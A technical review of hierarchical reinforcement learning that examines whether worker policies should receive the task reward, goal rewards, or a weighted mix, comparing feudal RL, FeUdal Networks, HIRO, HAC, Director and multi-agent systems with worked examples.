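# Should a subordinate policy see the top-level task reward? Withholding, mixing and translating reward in manager–worker reinforcement learning

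## The manager, the worker and the two rewards

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, policies at two or more levels learn a task together. Usually there are two levels, with a manager policy that sets subgoals and a worker policy that takes the actions. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a managerial hierarchy on a simple maze, and many later systems borrow from their design. Published systems differ in whether the worker learns from reaching its subgoals, from success at the overall task, or from a blend of the two. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* that the trade-offs have not yet been thoroughly examined.

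### Reward, return and value

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

Suppose a maze has two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in the left room, four moves from the doorway, and the target tile is in the right room, four moves past it. Stepping onto the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move gives 0. This is the task reward, which the environment gives for the overall task. It stands in for the aim of a principal, the person or organisation that wants the task done.

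Since rewards may come late, an agent needs a way to weigh them against time. The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next move, R₂ is the reward for the one after, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the target receives its reward of 1 on the eighth move, so its return from the start is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Its return from the doorway is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A detour lowers the return, so the short route is better.

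A value function gives a policy's expected return from each state. For the policy that walks straight, the value is 0.48 at the start and 0.73 at the doorway. An action also has a value, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. A first step in the wrong direction adds two moves, one out and one back, so its value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, here about 0.39 − 0.48 = −0.09.

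Values matter because the reward alone gives the agent little to learn from. The reward of 1 arrives on the eighth move and doesn't show which of the eight moves deserved the credit. In a larger maze, an untrained agent may wander for a very long time before it reaches the target.

### The two-level loop

We now add a manager above the worker. Every c steps, the manager observes the state and chooses a tile. The worker receives that tile as an extra input and moves for the next c steps. In this example, c is 4.

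The worker gets a reward of 1, called the goal reward, for reaching the named tile. In the simplest version, the worker learns only from this reward. The manager learns from the task reward that arrives while its subgoal is active. Suppose the manager names the doorway and the worker reaches it on the fourth move. The worker earns 1, but the manager has earned nothing yet. The manager then names the target, the worker reaches it on the eighth move, and both are rewarded. The manager's value for naming the doorway is the task reward from the first four moves, which is 0, plus 0.9⁴ times the doorway's value of 0.73. That comes to 0.48, the same figure as for the single policy. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the same bookkeeping in a grid maze and note that it allows a direct comparison between a hierarchical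 agent and an ordinary "flat" one.

If the manager chooses a far corner of the left room as the subgoal, the worker walks there and receives its full goal reward, but no task reward follows. The manager's estimate for that corner falls, and with more experience the manager chooses other tiles. The worker has nothing to correct, since it reached the subgoal.

The two policies usually learn at the same time, which makes the problem harder than the arithmetic suggests. Choosing the doorway as the subgoal is worth 0.48 only once the worker can reach doorways. Before then, a worker given that subgoal ends up somewhere else, and the manager learns a value that will soon be out of date. Manenti and Iannelli deal with this by shrinking the manager's learning steps faster than the worker's, so that the manager barely changes while the worker adapts to it. They prove that, under this and several other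 conditions, both sets of value estimates converge in mazes and other problems with finitely many states.

Subgoals can take forms other than tiles. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), a subgoal is a direction in an internal space that the network learns. The goal reward is the cosine between that direction and the one in which the state has moved, averaged over the last c steps, with c = 10. The manager emits a direction at every step and the worker follows the pooled sum of recent ones, so c is a horizon there rather than a waiting time. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017), every 100 steps the manager picks a patch of the screen or a feature inside the network, and the worker earns goal reward for making it change.

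*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, a system that sets a new subgoal every 8 steps. The subgoal is a state of a learned world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, and the goal reward measures how closely the present state resembles the subgoal. Director's manager learns from the task reward and from a bonus, at a tenth of the weight, for reaching unfamiliar states.

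The loop also works for teams. In *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (Yang, Borovikov and Zha, 2020), each player in a simulated sports game has an upper policy that picks a numbered skill and a lower policy that carries it out. Nobody defines the skills beforehand. A classifier predicts the skill's number from the player's movements, and the goal reward is the probability it assigns to the number the upper policy picked.

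### One formula for the worker's reward

All these systems fit one line:

r_worker = w_task·r_task + w_goal·r_goal

The two coefficients are the task weight and the goal weight. When both are above zero, the worker has a mixed reward.

With w_task = 0, the worker learns from the goal reward only. In the maze, it gets no reward for stepping onto the target unless the manager has named that tile. This is the reward hiding rule from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, and Director's standard worker follows it too. With w_goal = 0, the worker learns from the environment's reward only. It may still receive the named tile as an input, as Dilokthanakul and colleagues note of their own system, but it gets no goal reward for going there.

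Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, because doubling both weights doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This makes it possible to translate between papers that use different notation.

| System | w_task | w_goal | Range of the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | 1 | α | −1 to 1 per step |
| Feature control (Dilokthanakul and colleagues) | β | 1 − β | 0 to 0.05 per step |
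| Skill discovery (Yang and colleagues) | α | 1 − α | 0 to 1 |
| Director, variant with task reward (Hafner and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1 to 1 per step |
| Feudal Q-learning (Manenti and Iannelli) | ζ | 1 | positive on reaching the subgoal |

Raising α ties the worker more closely to its subgoals in FeUdal Networks, where α multiplies the goal reward, but less closely in skill discovery, where it multiplies the team's task reward. Yang and colleagues start training at α = 1.0, with no goal reward, and lower α in stages as the team's performance passes a threshold.

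The notations also differ in which of the worker's rewards can be removed. No finite α in FeUdal Networks removes the task reward, so Vezhnevets and colleagues had to test a worker without it as a separate variant. In their mixed runs, they drew α at random between 0 and 1, which never gave the goal reward the larger coefficient. In Feudal Q-learning, ζ = 0 removes the task reward, but no value of ζ removes the goal reward.

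Even after translation, weights from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the rewards differ in scale. Dilokthanakul and colleagues scale their goal reward by 0.05 and clip the task reward to lie between −1 and 1. With β = 0.75, a ratio of three to one in favour of the task, one point of task reward adds 0.75 to the worker's reward. A step that follows the subgoal perfectly adds at most 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125, so it takes sixty such steps to match one point of task reward. FeUdal Networks with α = ⅓ has the same three-to-one ratio, and its Atari experiments clip the task reward to the same range, but a step exactly in the required direction adds a third of a point, so three such steps match one point of task reward.

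A goal reward that arrives at every step can also outweigh a task reward that arrives once an episode, whatever the coefficients. The worker may also discount more steeply than the manager. In their main set of Atari comparisons, Vezhnevets and colleagues fixed the worker's discount factor at 0.95 and tried 0.99 for the manager. With those values, a task reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its size in the manager's return and 0.6 per cent in the worker's, so the worker in effect learns only from task rewards that are close at hand.

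### Earning the task reward, observing the task and knowing the aim

The formula defines the worker's reward but not what the worker can observe. The phrase "the worker sees the task reward" can refer to either receiving that reward or observing information about the task. In this report's maze, the designer could paint the target tile green and let the worker see the colour, but reward it only for reaching named tiles. The worker could then see which tile is the target, but the task would have no direct influence on what it learns to seek.

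Real systems contain such mixtures, sometimes as a by-product of other choices. For their 3D memory tasks, Vezhnevets and colleagues include the reward in every agent's observation, so it is an input there, whether or not it is also a training signal. Director's standard worker receives no task reward, but it gets its state from a world model trained partly to predict that reward. A worker that receives no task reward can therefore still get information about where that reward lies. Information hiding, the companion rule to reward hiding in the feudal design, also concerns what each level observes rather than the reward it receives.

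Giving the worker the manager's goal as input is separate from rewarding the worker for reaching it. In the maze, the worker could receive two tiles as input, its current subgoal and the manager's final target, and still earn reward only for reaching the first. The reverse happens in feudal Q-learning, where the worker's input is the state of the maze, the current subgoal and the number of steps since the manager last chose, none of which identifies the manager's goal. When ζ is above zero, the worker still earns task reward if it happens onto the target, and its value estimates come to favour that tile. Dayan and Hinton did not require workers to understand even the subgoals. Their lower levels start out without understanding the commands they receive and learn to maximise reward under each one.

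These distinctions affect how much an experiment can prove. If a change gives the worker both a new reward and a new input, a better score might come from either.

### How to judge a choice of weights

The obvious measure is the task score, the task reward the whole system collects per episode. It should be reported with the length of training, because two weightings may reach the same score after very different amounts of training. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical methods as typically giving up some final performance to learn from less data.

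Subgoal attainment measures how often, or how closely, the worker does what the current subgoal asks. In the maze, it is the share of four-move intervals in which the worker reaches the named tile. For FeUdal Networks it could be the average cosine, and for skill discovery the classifier's accuracy. It has to be measured separately from the task score. A worker with w_goal = 0 might walk straight to the target whatever tile the manager names, which would give a full task score but poor attainment. If a bad manager picks only dead ends, a worker that reaches all of them has perfect attainment and a task score of zero.

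Whether the worker reaches its subgoals matters most when people intend to use those subgoals. Hafner and colleagues decode Director's subgoals into images so that a person can inspect them, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a person could take over choosing skills for a computer-controlled teammate. Both uses depend on the worker following the subgoal it is given.

The remaining measure is how well the worker can be reused after the task changes. The experimenter moves the target tile, keeps the trained worker and restarts the manager's learning, then compares the number of episodes the system needs to perform well again with the number needed by an agent trained from scratch. Manenti and Iannelli run nearly this test, moving the target to a different room and letting the manager explore while the worker acts on what it has already learned. A worker that has learned to reach arbitrary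 tiles should still be useful, but one that has learned to head for the old target may hinder the manager.

"Transfer" in a paper's results does not always refer to this test. Vezhnevets and colleagues, for example, keep the same game but shorten each action from four frames to one. The task reward stays the same but the effect of the worker's actions changes, so the experiment mainly tests whether the manager can be reused.

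## The case for withholding the task reward

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes a hierarchy in which every manager has absolute power over the level below it and must satisfy the level above. Under its reward hiding rule, a subordinate earns the reward for reaching the subgoal its manager sets, even if that subgoal was a mistake. If it misses the subgoal, it earns nothing, even when its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.

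Only the manager has to learn which subgoals are worth setting. In a hierarchy with more levels, each manager withholds its own reward from the level below, so only the top manager learns from the task reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still presents the feudal design this way.

Information hiding works in both directions. A subordinate cannot see what task its manager received from above, and a manager cannot see what choices its subordinates made while carrying out a command. Each manager observes the state only as finely as its own choices require. It still needs the criterion for reaching a subgoal and the approximate cost of doing so. This is meant to make learning easier, since a policy that distinguishes fewer states has less to learn.

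### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tried the design in a 32×32 maze. One manager oversees the whole maze, four managers below it oversee a quarter each, and each quarter is divided into four again, down to single squares. Managers at the middle levels can order the agent to move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or to search for the target within the present one. The top manager can only order a search, and the lowest level can only move one square at a time.

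The lower levels do learn something about the target because of the search command. A subordinate earns reward for finding the target when its manager has ordered a search there, but not when its manager has ordered a move east.

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each move in each square directly from the task. After various amounts of training, up to 500 iterations, they measured how many steps each system took to reach the target, averaged over all starting squares. The feudal system did worse at first because many of its moves carried out no higher command, and it had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong region. After that, it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook Q-learning earlier as the task grew more complex.

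Dayan and Hinton attribute the later speed to exploration. Once a high-level manager's values favour another part of the maze, one command takes the agent there, and it need not explore every square on the way. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger system that plays the dungeon game NetHack. Its controller sets the weights in a combination of predefined reward functions. They also attribute the benefit of hierarchy in their method to increased exploration, rather than to long-term reasoning.

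Dayan and Hinton then moved the target. The feudal system again started slowly, because it kept searching the old location, and then again learned quickly. Its lower levels had already learned to cross the maze, including moves between quarters that the first task had never required. Ordinary Q-learning had learned only to reach the old target. The argument from reuse is that skills a worker learns for their own sake remain useful when the task changes. The search commands are an exception, because what the lower levels learned under them depends on where the target was.

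The experiment supports the feudal hierarchy as a whole but is weak evidence for reward hiding in particular. The flat learner had no managers, and Dayan and Hinton did not test a feudal system whose lower levels also earned the task reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reward hiding. They also made little effort to tune the learning parameters and advise care in interpreting the curves.

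### Learning before the first success

Under reward hiding, low-level managers can become competent "even if the highest level goal has never been satisfied", as Dayan and Hinton put it. This matters most when the task reward is rare.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with six states in a row. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The reward at the end of the episode is 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. An agent that moves at random reaches the sixth state in fewer than one episode in a hundred, and even the best policy reaches it in only one in five, for an average reward of about 0.21.

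Ordinary Q-learning converged on the 0.01 reward, while a simple version of Kulkarni and colleagues' h-DQN averaged about 0.13. The h-DQN manager could choose any state as a subgoal, and the worker earned reward only for reaching that state. When the manager chose a state far to the right, the worker was therefore rewarded for getting there, regardless of the final task reward.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the full h-DQN on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves to fetch a key, worth 100 points, and then open a door, worth 300. They first trained the worker for about 2.3 million steps on randomly chosen subgoals, then trained both levels together for about 2 million more. h-DQN reached around 400 points per episode, while a standard flat learner scored 0. Both levels receive the same four frames of the screen, so h-DQN withholds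 only the reward from the worker. The subgoals were objects on the screen, such as ladders and the key, identified by a custom-built detector, so part of the success is due to the people who chose objects as subgoals.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did without such a list. In their system, HIRO, the manager asks for a change g in the state itself, for example in the position and joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the state requested and the state reached:

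r_goal = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

A reward based on the manager's goals gives the worker something to learn from at every step. After up to 10 million steps of training, HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99 per cent of attempts. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on any of the tasks in the HIRO paper.

These results support giving the worker a goal reward more strongly than they support withholding the task reward. If the task gives a reward only on success, a worker with a mixed reward receives w_goal·r_goal at every step until the system first succeeds, which is the goal-only worker's reward multiplied by a constant. The two designs differ only after the first task reward, or when the task rewards every step.

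The worker's early learning also depends on useful subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues point out that if sparse task rewards leave the manager poorly trained, its subgoals may not help the worker learn. Ways around this include the random subgoals in h-DQN's first phase and Director's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

### Mistaken subgoals and the meaning of a command

Early in training, the manager's choices are close to random. Suppose it sets the far corner of the left room as the goal, and the worker wanders through the doorway and onto the target. If the worker received the task reward for this, its values for "go to the far corner" would start to favour the route to the target. Under reward hiding, these values depend only on reaching the far corner.

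Withholding the task reward also helps the manager, which has to learn what each subgoal leads to. This is easier if the worker responds to a given subgoal consistently. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) applied reward hiding to teams for this reason in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the manager's job as a principal–agent problem, the economist's term for getting someone to act on your behalf by choosing what to reward.

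One of Ahilan and Dayan's tests has two agents and 12 coloured landmarks. A speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the target, and a listener that can move does not. In the usual version, both earn more the closer the listener is to the target. Ahilan and Dayan kept this reward for the speaker but rewarded the listener for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named. Their system did far better than a shared-reward version with the same underlying learning algorithm. It also beat a method that trains each agent with access to everyone's observations and actions. The speaker learned to name the right landmark every time.

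This tests reward hiding more directly than the maze did, because the same two agents appear in both versions. However, the versions still differ in more than the reward. The hierarchical system had a fixed mapping from messages to landmarks, while the agents with the shared reward had to develop their own code. The hierarchical system's listener also trained for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn, and each message stayed in force for 8 of the 25 steps in an episode.

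Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, trained a two-level controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and keep the cart near the centre of its track. The high level issued a number, called the plan, once every 40 low-level steps. In one design, the plan was a target angle for the pole, and the low level learned to minimise the squared difference between the target and actual angles. Only the high level learned from the external reward. The final phase of training succeeded in nine experiments out of ten. A single-level controller working at the same speed succeeded in six out of thirty, though its successful runs took only slightly more steps in total.

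In the other design, both levels received the same external reward, and the plan reached the low level as an input with no set meaning. Given enough time, the low level's actions hardly depended on the plan. Jameson wrote that "the plans became disturbances to be rejected." Jameson then added a training term that forced the low level's prediction of future reward to depend on the plan. The low level now responded to the plan, but not always in a way the high level could use, and only five of fifteen experiments found a solution. Dayan and Hinton, who discuss both designs as contemporary work, write that both learned very effectively, but Jameson's own counts are much less favourable to this one.

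The second design has w_goal = 0, so it is evidence against dropping the goal reward, but it provides little evidence about adding some task reward to it. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew that distinction in FeUdal Networks. They expected that training the whole network on the task alone would make the manager's outputs lose their meaning as directions, so they gave the worker a goal reward. But they also kept the task reward in the worker's training, rejecting what they called "completely concealing" it.

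### When the worker misses its subgoal

If a manager sends an untrained worker to a doorway and the worker ends up in a corner, the manager learns nothing about the doorway. Dayan and Hinton therefore let a manager update its values only when every level below it did as ordered, so that it learns only from "honest labour". The lower levels have to learn first, because higher managers get little usable experience until the levels below them can carry out commands. The higher managers then learn fast, since they have far fewer states to deal with. The system also needs a time limit, in case a manager orders something impossible.

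The rule gives another reason to withhold the task reward, because whenever a worker abandons its subgoal for something more rewarding, the manager loses experience it could have learned from.

Throwing data away is expensive, so later systems edit it instead. HIRO keeps a store of past experience, including subgoals that an earlier version of the worker carried out differently. Before the manager learns from a stored stretch of c steps, Nachum and colleagues replace its subgoal with one that would make the present worker behave as the old one did. They try ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate g̃ they compute

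−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

where a_i is the action the worker took at step i and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action the present worker would take in the same state. The candidate with the highest score becomes the new label. If the old worker went to the corner when told to go to the doorway, and the present worker would take that path only when told to go to the corner, the record now has the manager asking for the corner.

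HIRO did fairly well without this correction on the easier tasks. The correction clearly helped on the two hardest, in which the robot must push a block out of its way or into a chasm to make a bridge. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem. That worked best on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to keep learning as the robot reached new places.

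*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler edit in its system, HAC. If the manager asked for state A and the worker ended in state B, HAC records B as the state the manager asked for. The manager therefore learns as if its worker were perfect, and can find a good sequence of subgoals before the real worker can follow it. HAC edits the worker's experience in a similar way. The worker's reward is 0 on reaching the subgoal and −1 at every other step, so an untrained worker receives almost nothing but −1s. HAC adds a copy of each attempt, with the subgoal changed to a state the worker did reach, so that every attempt provides at least one success.

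With only these edits, the manager never learns that some subgoals are too far away. Levy and colleagues therefore test 30 per cent of the manager's subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without exploratory noise, and if it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty equal to the number of steps the worker was allowed. Without the tests, managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. Penalising every miss, including those caused by noise, made managers too cautious. A two-level version of HAC beat HIRO on three simulated control tasks, but HIRO lacks the extra copies for the worker, so the edit to the manager's records may not explain the whole difference.

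Unreachable subgoals remain a problem. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) reports that hindsight relabelling often fails to correct them, and proposes using failures and partial successes to estimate the limits of what the worker can reach. Director does not need to edit stored experience, because Hafner and colleagues train both levels on sequences that the world model has just generated with the current policies.

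| System | Worker's reward | What the manager learns from when the worker misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal maze system | Paid for completing the command | Nothing |
| h-DQN | Paid for reaching the named object or state | The result as it happened |
| HIRO | Negative distance to the requested state | The result, under a subgoal that fits the present worker |
| HAC | 0 at the subgoal, −1 elsewhere | The result, under the state reached, with a penalty in some tests |
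| Director | Similarity to the subgoal in direction and length | The result, in newly imagined sequences |

None of these workers receives the task reward directly.

### What a goal-only worker reveals about the manager

Hafner and colleagues had a further reason for withholding the task reward from Director's worker. They observe that earlier attempts to learn a hierarchy from sparse rewards had to give the low level the task reward, "calling into question the benefit of their high-level controller." Their main example is FeUdal Networks, where both levels learn from the task reward. A worker with that reward might have solved the task without a manager, so a high score does not show that the subgoals helped.

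Director's standard worker has no such route. Its goal reward compares the present state with the subgoal, both vectors of 1,024 numbers in the world model. Each vector is first divided by the larger of their two lengths, so the worker earns the maximum only if the two match in both direction and length. An ordinary cosine ignores length, so the worker could have stayed near the origin, where a small movement is enough to point in any direction. This reward does not depend on the task, so if Director scores well, the manager must have chosen subgoals that lead to task reward.

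This argument is about what an experiment can prove, and it holds even if a worker given the task reward scores higher. Hafner and colleagues found that such a worker did score higher, but still kept the goal-only worker as their standard version.

### What the rule costs

Dayan and Hinton concede that their design can be very inefficient, because subordinates must learn to carry out every command their manager might give, useful or not. They therefore expect it to help mainly where the tasks change. HIRO may have a similar problem. When Nachum and colleagues gave the worker extra practice by relabelling its experience with random subgoals, it learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. They suspect that the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any subgoal, including many that the manager would never set.

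Hiding information also has drawbacks. A manager that sees only large regions cannot distinguish two squares in the same region, even if a barrier stands between them. Dayan and Hinton consider this the more serious worry, since it can make a problem insoluble. The division into regions also led to some poor routes. At one square in the maze, the trained system preferred to go north when south was better.

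They also admit that a subordinate given access to the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every subordinate had that access, each would face a problem as large as the original, and the hierarchy would have no purpose. Access alone would not lead a worker to bypass its manager, since a worker that receives only the goal reward has no incentive to leave its subgoal for the target.

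## The case for mixing the task reward in

Suppose the manager in the two-room maze sets the tile next to the target as the worker's goal. A worker that earns only the goal reward walks to that tile and has no reason to go further, although the task reward is one move away. Adding some task reward gives it a reason to take the last step. Vezhnevets and colleagues called their mixed reward in FeUdal Networks "a softer approach" than reward hiding.

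### The worker's objective in FeUdal Networks

Write s for the state in the network's internal space and g for the direction the manager sets there. The worker's goal reward at step t is

r_goal = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

With c = 10, if six of the ten cosines are 1 and the other four are 0, the reward is 0.6. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary place. The same direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, can also be useful in many situations.

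The worker maximises R + αR^I, where R is the discounted return from the task reward and R^I is the discounted return from the goal reward. A critic, the part of the network that predicts returns, estimates the value of both. The worker's advantage is the actual outcome minus the critic's estimate V:

A = R + αR^I − V

A positive advantage makes the chosen action more likely. Suppose the goal return is weighted by α = 0.5 and the critic predicts a task return of 0.2 and a goal return of 4, so V = 2.2. If the worker follows its subgoal unusually well and the returns are 0.2 and 5, the advantage is 0.5. If it leaves the subgoal to pick up a nearby task reward and the returns are 1.2 and 3, the advantage is again 0.5, so training strengthens both actions equally.

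The worker's steeper discounting lets it "be more greedy" while the manager gives more weight to distant rewards. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps in the worker's return and about 693 in the manager's, so the worker relies on the manager's subgoals for more distant rewards. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses the same discount factors in its FeUdal Networks baseline, sets α at 0.5, and adds a description of the overall task to the network's input.

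The manager learns from the task reward alone. After c steps, its learning rule compares the direction the manager set with the direction in which the state moved. If the task return was better than expected, training turns the manager's direction towards the actual movement, and otherwise away from it. The manager can therefore still learn when a worker leaves its subgoal for a task reward, whereas Dayan and Hinton's system discarded such experience. However, Vezhnevets and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the worker's movements cluster around the directions it receives. They rely on the goal reward to make that roughly true, so a larger share of task reward makes the assumption less likely to hold.

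### A safeguard against ignoring the subgoal

A worker that earns the task reward might learn to act on its observations alone and ignore the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried to prevent this through the design of the network. The network sums the manager's recent directions and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a vector w of 16 numbers. The worker uses the observation and its own memory to produce another 16-number vector for each available action. The action's score is the dot product of this vector and w, and actions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

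Many network layers also add a learned constant, called a bias, to their output. With a bias in this layer, training could shrink the effect of the directions to zero and leave w fixed, so the worker could choose its actions without the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues left the bias out, and they conclude that the manager's output "always influences the final policy".

This guarantee is limited, because the worker can ignore the differences between subgoals as long as the subgoals have something in common. Suppose w had only two numbers, and the manager's directions always produced either (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.5). A worker that put a zero in second place for every action would give the same scores in both cases, because the first number never changes and so acts as a bias.

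A worker can respond to every subgoal and still do the wrong thing. One that goes left when told "right" and right when told "left" fully satisfies the design. Only the goal reward links each subgoal to the intended direction. Jameson had a similar problem with the pole-balancing controller. Forcing the low level to respond to the plan did not make its responses useful.

### Subgoals too coarse for the task

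Suppose the maze's manager can name rooms but not tiles. A worker that earns only the goal reward learns to enter the right-hand room, but it has no reward from which to learn the last four moves to the target. Dayan and Hinton solved this problem with a special search command, which mixing in the task reward makes unnecessary.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues give this reason for their mixture, which they say enables the worker "to learn fine-grained behaviour". In their screen-patch version, the manager has 36 patches to choose from, and the goal reward depends on how much of the screen's change happens inside the chosen one:

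r_goal = 0.05 × (squared change in the patch) / (squared change in the whole screen)

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character earned this reward by going to the chosen patch and jumping around in it. None of the patches corresponds to "take the key". The manager can also choose a 37th option that gives no goal reward, so the worker receives only the task reward for the next 100 steps.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues conclude that if some task reward is "leaking" to the worker, the designer need not make the subgoals complete. The subgoals need only help the worker explore, and the task reward can teach it the details. In one sequence from the same game, the worker goes to a patch over a ladder. The manager then picks a different patch, but the worker ignores it and takes the key. Dilokthanakul and colleagues count this in favour of mixing, because the worker is "not completely at the mercy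 of the meta-controller". But the worker also failed to reach its subgoal, which would be a fault to someone who wanted to direct the character by choosing patches.

Their workers without task reward scored very poorly, which is consistent with the argument. But they later found that a single-level agent with the same mixed reward did as well as the hierarchical one in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the mixture may have helped without much contribution from the manager. The argument is also weaker when subgoals can specify more, as in HIRO, where the manager can set a particular position for the robot's joints.

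### Learning while the subgoals are still poor

While the manager's subgoals are still close to random, a worker rewarded only for reaching them learns to reach places that may not matter. Mixing in the task reward lets the worker also learn from any task reward it comes across. Manenti and Iannelli added the task reward to the worker's reward in feudal Q-learning and found that it sped up convergence. Their convergence proof covers this case because it allows any bounded worker reward.

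Mixing in the task reward adds nothing until the first task reward arrives, so this reason for mixing applies best to tasks that give rewards often. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) includes such tasks, in which simulated robots earn reward for the distance they cover. Each limb has its own worker. In the deeper versions of the hierarchy, sub-managers direct groups of limbs, such as a leg, and a single manager directs the sub-managers.

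In Marzi and colleagues' method, every level below the manager receives the full task reward plus the average goal reward of that level. They add the task reward because intermediate levels "can commit to sub-optimal behaviors" if they learn from the goal reward alone. The policy that sets a sub-manager's subgoals and the workers that receive subgoals from it are all still learning. With only the goal reward, the sub-manager may learn to achieve subgoals that don't help with the task. The task reward gives every level a signal that does not depend on the quality of the subgoals.

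The worker's goal reward in the robot tasks is

r_goal = cos(g, s′ − s) + 1

where g is the average of the subgoals from the levels above, and s and s′ are the limb's states before and after the action. The reward runs from 0 to 2. Marzi and colleagues add the 1 because the subgoals are learned vectors with no meaning at first, and they did not want to penalise workers for failing to follow them. In another of their tasks, workers relabel the points of a network until each cluster has its own label. A subgoal there is simply a target label, so its meaning is clear from the start. A worker gains 0.01 at each step if it has the right label and loses 0.01 if it does not.

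Adding 1 also changes what the robots' workers learn to do, because the goal reward then partly rewards staying upright, whatever subgoal the manager sets. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot crashes. A worker that always moves at right angles to its subgoal but keeps the robot upright collects 1,000 points of goal reward, while one that follows every subgoal perfectly but crashes after 400 steps collects 800.

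The task reward may also have a wider influence here than in FeUdal Networks, where the workers' short horizon limits its effect. Marzi and colleagues train each level with an evolutionary method, which tries many versions of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward over an episode, so their workers do not have that short horizon.

Marzi and colleagues treat the mixture as a compromise and hope that better training methods will make hierarchies "less reliant on the external reward". A later design, from *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaces such mixtures with a reward for each lower level based on the advantage computed at the level above.

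### Skills that are useful as well as distinct

In Yang and colleagues' sports game, the goal reward depends only on how easily the classifier can recognise a player's skill, so a player could earn it by running in circles without helping the team. Adding more skills makes it more likely that some are useful, but it also makes the upper policies' problem harder. Three players have 64 joint choices with four skills each and 512 with eight. Yang and colleagues therefore use the team's reward to make the skills useful, and the goal reward only to make them recognisable.

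Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical reason why distinct skills may not be useful. Many methods maximise the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much the state reveals about which skill is active. With four equally likely skills, it cannot exceed two bits. An agent can reach that limit with small differences between skills, after which exploring widely or adapting to a partner does not increase it. Their main remedy is a better goal reward, which compares how the same skill looks with different partners. Adding task reward is therefore not the only way to make skills more useful.

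The same researchers use an explicit mixture in a related system for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, give the worker

r_worker = r_task + τ·r_goal

where τ sets the weight of the goal reward. The goal reward measures how far the worker's action probabilities under the current skill differ from its average over all skills. If two skills are equally likely, and one always moves left while the other always moves right, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both skills lead to the same actions, it is 0. This reward makes the skills differ but does not determine what either should do, so the worker needs the task reward to learn useful ones. The stated reason for the mixture starts from the opposite problem, which is that a worker trained on the task reward alone tends to behave the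 same way under every skill.

### Task first, skills later

Yang and colleagues start the task weight α at 1.0, so the players at first learn only to play well. After every 100 training episodes, the team plays 20 evaluation matches. If it wins more than 70 per cent of them, α falls by 0.01, down to a minimum of 0.6. Reaching 0.6 takes 40 reductions, and so at least 4,000 of the 50,000 training episodes. A team that never passes 70 per cent receives no goal reward.

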